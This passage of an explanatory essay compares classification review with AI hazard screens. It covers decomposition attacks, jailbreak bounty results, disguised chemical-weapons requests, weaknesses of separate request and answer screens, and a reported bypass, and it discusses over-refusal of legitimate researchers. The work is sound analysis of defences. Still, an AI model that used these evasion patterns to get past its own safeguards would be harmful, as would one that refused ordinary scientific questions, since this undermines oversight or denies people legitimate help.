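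People can split a hazardous request into innocent parts in much the same way. Imagine that one user in 10,000 is trying to build a weapon, and that such users are three times as likely as others to ask each of ten textbook questions. Asking one of these questions raises the chance that a user is building a weapon to about three in 10,000, which is too low to justify blocking the question. If the questions were independent pieces of evidence, asking all ten would multiply the odds by 3^10, or about 59,000, and raise the chance to 86%.

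The real increase would be smaller, because students writing an essay also ask several related questions. Still, screening one question at a time discards most of the evidence. Reading the whole conversation recovers some of it. Reviewing many conversations together, as the second stage of Anthropic's nuclear screen does, could recover more, but that stage covers only flagged conversations, and innocent questions aren't flagged. A company also can't see what people ask its competitors' models, just as a Navy reviewer may never see the State Department cable that completes a secret.

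### A screen trained from written rules

Anthropic designed screening models called Constitutional Classifiers to withstand adversarial phrasing. The design starts from a written policy that the company calls a "constitution". In the chemical weapons example, the policy permits explaining high-school chemistry but forbids help with purifying restricted chemicals.

An AI model with no refusal training then writes requests and answers for each category. Software translates and rewords these examples to make them more varied, and a model adds simulated attacks. Anthropic uses the results to train two screens, one for requests and one for answers.

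Sharma and colleagues ran two main tests, each on a different system. In the first, they offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak of a prototype. About 183 active participants together spent more than 3,000 hours on it. None of their 113 reports contained answers to all ten target questions with even half the detail an unprotected model would give.

For most of the programme, the attackers could learn which of their answers had passed and try again, which gave them an advantage over a real novice, who would have trouble judging the answers. But the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic to Claude, so it was far too strict to use.

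Successful attempts often exploited the grading more than the screen. Some long answers, for instance, earned points without giving much useful help. Researchers traced one apparent universal jailbreak to a fault in the surrounding software, which kept sending text for a short time after the screen had flagged it. A records office could make the same kind of mistake by marking a page correctly and then posting the wrong file.

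In the second test, Sharma and colleagues attacked a more practical system with a fixed set of 5,681 disguised requests about chemical weapons. The training data had left out these kinds of disguise. According to Anthropic, the new screens cut the attacks' success rate from 86% to 4.4%. On 5,000 real conversations, they raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. They also added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

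This was a large improvement, with a modest increase in false alarms. But 4.4% is the average miss rate on requests that nobody revised after a refusal. At that rate, someone who made 20 independent attempts would have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. The bounty hunters had attacked the other system, so their failure is weak evidence about this one.

### Judging the request and the answer together

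In later tests, attackers found a weakness in using separate screens for requests and answers. An answer could look harmless by itself and hazardous only when read with the request. The two Marigold memos posed the same problem, but here it arose within a single conversation. Thirteen attacks that Cunningham and colleagues call high-risk got past this design, and four of them drew substantial answers to every target question.

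Cunningham and colleagues replaced the pair with one screen that reads each answer alongside the request. This took 50% more computation, so they added a first stage that needs little. In the final version, the first stage is a probe, a small program that checks the main model's internal calculations for signs of harmful content. It passes about 5.5% of conversations to a stronger screen, and the scores from both stages together determine whether the system refuses.

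As with the nuclear screen, the second stage can dismiss the first stage's false alarms. Combining the scores from the probe and the stronger screen also helps, because the two tend to make different mistakes. The final system adds only about 1% to the compute needed to run the model.

| System | High-risk attacks found | Attempts | All traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier design, retested | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
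| Request and answer together | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| With a cheap first stage | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Final system | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The single success in 198,000 attempts was a high-risk attack, a method that gets substantial answers to more than five of eight target questions. One such attack can produce many hazardous answers, and attempts that got only one or two answers don't count as successes, so the figure is not a miss rate. Somebody who knew the successful method could expect it to work on most of the questions, whereas a miss rate of one in 198,000 would give 20 tries only a one in 10,000 chance of success.

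Luck also matters when so few attacks succeed. At the earlier design's rate, testers would have found an average of about 3.7 high-risk attacks in 198,000 attempts, and one or none about 12% of the time. Testers found 8 in 993,000 attempts against the three newer designs combined, compared with 13 in 695,000 against the earlier one, which is better evidence that reading the request and answer together helps. The comparison is still rough because the target questions and rewards changed between tests.

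Hours of work may be a better measure than attempts. Testers spent about 1,700 hours on the final system, roughly ten months of full-time work for one person, and the one high-risk attack took 30 hours to find. That much work would deter someone who is only curious, but a well-funded group could spend far more time.

When Cunningham and colleagues measured the earlier design again, it refused 0.073% of traffic, so the final version's 0.05% is a drop of about a third on a like-for-like basis. Anthropic's figure of an 87% drop compares the 0.05% with the first generation's 0.38%. The two intermediate versions refused less than the final one.

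The figure also covers all traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025, most of which presumably had nothing to do with weapons. The probe by itself flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the other screens did, so a chemist could have a much worse experience than the average user. The figure also doesn't describe Anthropic's newer models, because Claude Fable 5 launched six months later with almost all biology blocked.

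### What still gets through

No tester in Anthropic's programme found a universal jailbreak of the final system. But experts outside the programme found some for the version whose first stage uses little compute, with automated tools and a lot of effort. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in December 2025 that it had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested.

Universal jailbreaks are getting harder to find. According to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, testers at the AI Security Institute (AISI) needed minutes to find one for one generation of models and several hours for the next, about a 40-fold increase. However, in February 2026 AISI announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. The time experts need is a good measure of protection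 only if the work can't be automated.

A bypass can also have serious consequences even when it gives attackers little help. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes how Amazon researchers got the model to identify software flaws that its screens should have kept it from discussing. After learning of their report, the American government imposed export controls, and Anthropic withdrew the model from everyone for more than two weeks. Anthropic says weaker models could find the same flaws, so the bypass gave attackers little they didn't already have.

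Anthropic trained a new screen that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but flags harmless coding requests more often. A fix like this works most reliably against the attack that prompted it. The company thinks it is "probably impossible" to make any model fully resistant.

Instead it relies partly on what it calls a safety margin, setting the threshold so low that the screen also blocks many requests that are probably harmless. An attack that shifts the boundary slightly then lets through only the harmless requests just inside it, and the dangerous ones stay blocked. The cost rule for a single threshold leaves out this reason to accept false alarms, because it assumes the text won't change in response to the screen.

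A margin doesn't stop an attack that gets far past the boundary, and it blocks some harmless requests from ordinary users whether or not anyone attacks. In September 2026 Anthropic said it had chosen a wide margin for the cybersecurity screens on Fable 5.1, the next version, and had found no evidence of an attack in the most serious category.

The fifth condition was that nobody wrote the text to beat the screen. This holds for old records, though a program can still misjudge them, but it may hold less well for new ones. If the Air Force gets a tool that proposes markings while people write, an engineer who wants to avoid handling a Confidential memo could keep rewording it until the tool proposes "unclassified".

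Most users of an AI model don't write their requests to get past its screen, but the most dangerous users do. A records office can multiply its program's miss rate by the number of sensitive records to estimate how many it will release. An AI developer can estimate false alarms in a similar way, because people with harmless questions seldom try to beat the screen. To estimate the danger from a determined attacker, the developer needs to know how much time and skill a successful attack takes, how many questions the attack then works on, and how good the answers are.

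## Who is asking, and who can appeal

A reviewer who declassifies the Marigold memo releases it to everyone, including foreign navies, so the text has to be safe for anyone to read. An AI model answers one person at a time, and the harm depends partly on who that person is. A novice may be unable to follow a laboratory method and an expert may already know it, so the answer makes the most difference to somebody in between. The harm also depends on the person's purpose and on what help they could get elsewhere.

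### Clearance and need-to-know

Secrecy systems take account of the reader while a document is still secret. Obama's order sets three conditions for access. An agency must have judged the person eligible, which is what people usually mean by a security clearance. The person must also have signed a nondisclosure agreement and have a need-to-know, meaning they need the particular information to do an authorised government job.

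A clearance covers a whole level of secrecy and rests on a judgement about whether the person can be trusted, while need-to-know depends on the person's job. An engineer with a Top Secret clearance who designs submarine radios has no right to read the Marigold memo, although it is only Confidential. A technician who repairs the buoys needs the paragraph about depth but not the one about the foreign harbour, and the officer arranging the next trial may need only the one about the harbour.

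The order also lets agencies waive the need-to-know requirement for historians if they decide in writing that access is consistent with national security and take steps to protect the information. A historian can therefore read a classified file that the public can't, though these distinctions between readers end once the file is declassified.

### Vetted access in 2026

In 2026, AI companies built similar arrangements for people whose legitimate work kept setting off hazard screens. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, a help page updated in October, describes three tiers for security professionals, each relaxing the company's cybersecurity screens further than the last.

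| Tier | Who can apply | Work it allows | Maximum users | Target time for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Incident response, malware analysis, checking vulnerabilities | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Organisations | Authorised attacks on systems to test them, writing exploits | 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Organisations | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | 25 | None |

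Individuals prove their identity with a physical passport or similar document and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations give a legal name, an address and a registration number. A company's own red team must also confirm that someone with authority over each system approves every test in advance, and support this with evidence such as professional certificates or a redacted test report. Anthropic reviews applications for the top tier together with the US government, and applicants must explain what they can't do with Red Team Access, which is close to a need-to-know test.

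Some requests remain forbidden in every tier, including requests for help with extortion and those with a stated malicious purpose. The biology screens also apply in every tier, so a verified penetration tester gets no extra help with biological viruses.

OpenAI has separate arrangements for biology. Its *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* invites organisations to apply for wider use of its ordinary models. The research must fit the institution's mission, and the terms cover controls against insider misuse, a named person to oversee access, and a report to OpenAI within 24 hours of any suspected misuse. A more specialised model, GPT-Rosalind, went to selected business customers in April, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026). OpenAI's *Request access* for that model tells organisations to admit only people with a "defined, approved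 need", and applicants go through a government ID check.

OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* describes a third scheme, for selected institutions. Once an institution is approved, the models may give it more detailed answers on dual-use subjects, but they still block help with making weapons.

In August 2026, while Fable 5 was still blocking professional biology, Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* announced the first participants in a programme developed with the US government. They could use Mythos models, the company's most capable class, for life sciences research. George Liu's *Anthropic Trusted Access For Claude Mythos 5.1 & Fable 5.1* describes the next version of Mythos as identical to Fable except for more permissive safeguards for vetted users. So one model can answer a vetted biologist and refuse someone else who types the same words, much as the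 Navy can show a memo to the technician but not to the radio engineer.

Most of the users who have written about these schemes couldn't get access. In *Censoring policies for Biology in the name of the 'Trusted Access'*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a virologist in Taiwan says that researchers there often pay for their own accounts and that the university has no institutional account to apply through. An immunology student in the United States reports being restricted in half of their work despite having already shown OpenAI an ID. One blocked question was whether infected cells become more acidic as a virus multiplies. These complaints come from people annoyed enough to post, so they don't show how common the problem is. But OpenAI's form is for organisations, so the rule they object to does exist.

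Security researchers have had similar trouble. AppSec Santa (2026) describes asking Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to explain malware that steals login tokens. Claude Code refused and linked to the verification programme. In a forum thread called *Anthropic Cybersecurity Verification Program*, a user who reached Claude through the coding tool Cursor learned that verification was open only to enterprise teams. Anthropic now accepts individuals who apply directly for the lowest tier. It warns that reviews for Red Team Access are taking longer than two weeks, and that approved users may still be blocked from work their tier allows.

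Verified accounts are also a target for thieves. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes criminals who stole keys, the codes that let software send requests to an AI model. They used one key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. The verification programme requires members to replace such keys at least every seven days, and from 15 December 2026 it won't accept long-lived keys even in the lowest tier. This limits how long a thief can pose as a vetted user, but a thief could still send many requests in a week.

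### Scientists whose purpose nobody could establish

The same report describes five cases in which scientists used Claude for work that could support biological weapons. Anthropic does not claim that any of the scientists intended harm. It withholds their names, institutions and countries, so outsiders can't check its account.

In the first case, Anthropic's screen blocked a request for help with a grant application. The project would have altered the chikungunya virus in ways that affect how it spreads and evades immunity. Such work can help develop vaccines, and the application presented the researchers as civilians, but they planned to work at a military institute. The request came through a service that gave dozens of life scientists hidden access to American models from countries where Anthropic doesn't operate.

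The second case involved a researcher who exchanged thousands of messages with Claude about how bird flu adapts to mammals. The screens on stronger models had limited this person to two weaker ones, and Anthropic estimates that the help was mostly clerical. In the third case, Opus 5 drafted an entire grant application on poxviruses in about an hour. The screen allowed it because the stated aim was to weaken the virus, although the same knowledge could help someone preserve or strengthen it.

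The last two researchers worked on venoms and toxins, largely for medical purposes, within state-supported programmes. One of them told Claude to keep the identity of certain toxins and viral proteins vague in progress reports. The screen let most of this work through by design. Anthropic had built it to keep novices away from known weapons, and these were experts working on new molecules.

These cases are a hard test for vetted access because the people in them were working scientists. Several would probably have passed a check for a real laboratory and a plausible research purpose. Volz likewise reports in the New York Times article *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* that the company could not tell whether the research was legitimate.

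Most of the warning signs concerned the scientists' circumstances, such as the military institute, the vague reports and the disguised locations. The disguised locations are weak evidence because Anthropic doesn't offer Claude in those countries, so a scientist there with a harmless project would also have to hide their location to use it. When the company searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions of hostile states, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. It closed the accounts in the two toxin cases for breaking its location rules, so it never had to determine what the research was for.

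Even an honest scientist may not know that their research serves a weapons programme. Anthropic gives the example of Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, which employed thousands of researchers, most of whom believed they were doing basic or defensive work. If one of these researchers applied for vetted access today and sincerely described their work as defensive, even a perfect test of honesty would not reveal the problem.

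Identity checks work better against people who lie about who they are. The report also describes someone who used Claude to write documents for an anti-torpedo weapon and claimed to be a manufacturer in the American defence sector. Anthropic thinks this person was connected to a Chinese defence company. A request for a business registration number might have exposed the claim as false at once.

Anthropic concludes that advanced biology help is safe to offer only through programmes for trusted users. The five cases support part of this. They show that a screen that reads only text can't tell work on a treatment from work on a weapon when both need the same experiments, but they don't show that vetting can. Vetting gives the company a named institution, a record of what its staff asked, and somebody to hold responsible if something goes wrong. It has the same limits as security clearances.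 Aldrich Ames passed the CIA's checks and still sold its secrets to Moscow for years.

### Appeals against secrecy

Any reviewer or screen that errs towards caution will withhold harmless things, and the people it turns away are in a good position to complain. The American secrecy system gives them a formal route called mandatory declassification review, in which anyone from the public can ask an agency to review a classified document if they describe it well enough for staff to find it. The agency must release whatever no longer meets the standard for secrecy, unless another law protects it. Documents involved in a pending lawsuit and those in certain intelligence files exempt from searches are not eligible.

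A requester who is refused can appeal within the agency, and then to the Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel. Its members come from the departments of State, Defense and Justice, the National Archives, the office of the Director of National Intelligence and the National Security Adviser's staff. The CIA joins when its own information is at issue. The panel reads the withheld text and can order it declassified, although the agency's head may ask the president to reverse the decision. Officials who already have access to a document can also challenge its marking, and those disputes can reach the same panel.

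The panel overrules agencies about 70% of the time, according to the National Security Archive. An overruling may release a whole document or only one more sentence, so the panel may have released much less than 70% of the text that agencies withheld. Appeals can also take years, so the panel may overrule some decisions because a fact that was sensitive at the first review has since become harmless.

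The larger difficulty is that the panel sees only the cases people bring to it. Suppose that agencies withhold 10,000 documents, requesters appeal 100 of them, and the panel overrules the agency on 70. Then at least 70 of the 10,000 were wrongly withheld and at least 30 were rightly withheld. The panel never reviewed the other 9,900, so the share of wrongly withheld documents could be anywhere from 0.7% to 99.7%.

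People presumably appeal when they think they can win, which would make the true share lower than 70%. But requesters can't read the withheld text, so they may choose cases more for their historical interest than for their chance of success. An agency could estimate the true share by sending the panel a random sample of uncontested refusals. If the panel overruled 5 out of 100, the agency could estimate that 5% of uncontested refusals were false alarms, give or take a few percentage points.

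Appeals can't find misses at all. Nobody asks a panel to reconsider a document that an agency has released.

### What a refused user can do

Rewording a refused request sometimes works, but repeated attempts may look like an attack. Anthropic also had a form, *Cyber Use Case*, for people who thought its screens had blocked legitimate security work. The form offered an "adjustment" of the safeguards for that user through the verification programme. Unsuccessful applicants can apply again after seven days. Anthropic makes the decision and reserves the right to narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that violates its policies. OpenAI can end access without a refund.

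| | Withheld record | Refused request |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides the appeal | The agency, then a panel from several agencies | The company that refused |
| What they examine | The text | Mainly the applicant |
| Result of success | Anyone may read the record | One user or organisation gets looser screens |

The last row matters most for finding false alarms. If the panel releases a paragraph about the Marigold buoy, it corrects the mistake for everybody, but if OpenAI approves one virologist's university, the screen may still block the question about acidity in infected cells for all the virologists who haven't applied. The screen was wrong to block the question, and granting approval treats it as one that only trusted people should ask.

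A developer could let users contest individual refusals, then have specialists read a sample of the contested refusals and another of the uncontested ones. If the screen had misjudged the text of a request, the developer would correct the screen's training examples, which would benefit everyone. If the text was dangerous in the wrong hands, the user could apply for vetted access. Attackers would file complaints too, so it would be safer not to tell anyone immediately which wording had nearly passed.

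The most common remedy for a refusal may be to use a different company's model, as the Taiwanese virologist threatens to do. The service in Anthropic's first case automatically sent biology questions to more permissive models, and its developer ran a test that failed if such a question reached Claude. A refusal that sends both harmless and dangerous researchers to the same competitor delays the harmless ones and adds little safety.

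### Judging by content alone

There are good reasons for a screen to ignore who is asking. A screen that reads only the text treats an independent researcher and a famous institute alike, and users don't have to prove their identity. Outsiders can test it with a fixed set of prompts, which is harder when the answer depends on a private file about each user. Also, once a vetted biologist has an answer, the company can't stop them from sharing it with someone unvetted, whereas a government can at least prosecute an official who leaks a secret. To limit this problem, Anthropic allows security firms to give clients finished work that the firm's staff have reviewed, but not the model's raw output.

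The argument against screening requests without knowing who is asking is that the right response sometimes depends on the user. The BioTIER benchmark, for example, reserves a tier of prompts for verified researchers. Without information about the user, a screen must either refuse those prompts from verified researchers or allow them from everyone else.

Suppose refusing a harmless researcher costs $100 and answering someone who means harm costs $1 million on average. Under the earlier rule for setting a threshold, the model should answer only if the chance of bad intent is below about one in 10,000. If the chance is one in 2,000 among everyone who asks a certain question, the model should refuse. But if a check passes 90% of honest applicants and 5% of dangerous ones, the odds of bad intent are 18 times lower among those who pass, or about one in 36,000, so the model should answer them.

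Either of two changes to these invented numbers would reverse the result. If dangerous applicants have real laboratories and pass as often as honest ones, the check provides no information and the chance stays at one in 2,000. If the dangerous people who pass are ten times as able to use the answer, the cost of helping one rises to $10 million, the threshold falls to one in 100,000, and the model should refuse even vetted users. Anthropic's five cases suggest that both possibilities are worth taking seriously in biology. Vetting can rest on firmer evidence in cybersecurity, because the owner of a computer system can confirm that a test is authorised, whereas nobody can give similar confirmation on behalf of everyone a new pathogen might infect.

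The sixth condition is that the decision depends on the text and not on who asks. Declassification meets this condition by definition, because declassified text is released to everyone. Among hazardous requests, the condition holds for the least and most dangerous. A school biology question should get an answer whoever asks it, and both companies refuse to help even vetted users with certain kinds of harm. The condition fails for the professional questions in between. For those, a developer can learn more from the rules on clearance and need-to-know than from declassification review. Under those rules, even a trusted person gets only what the job requires.
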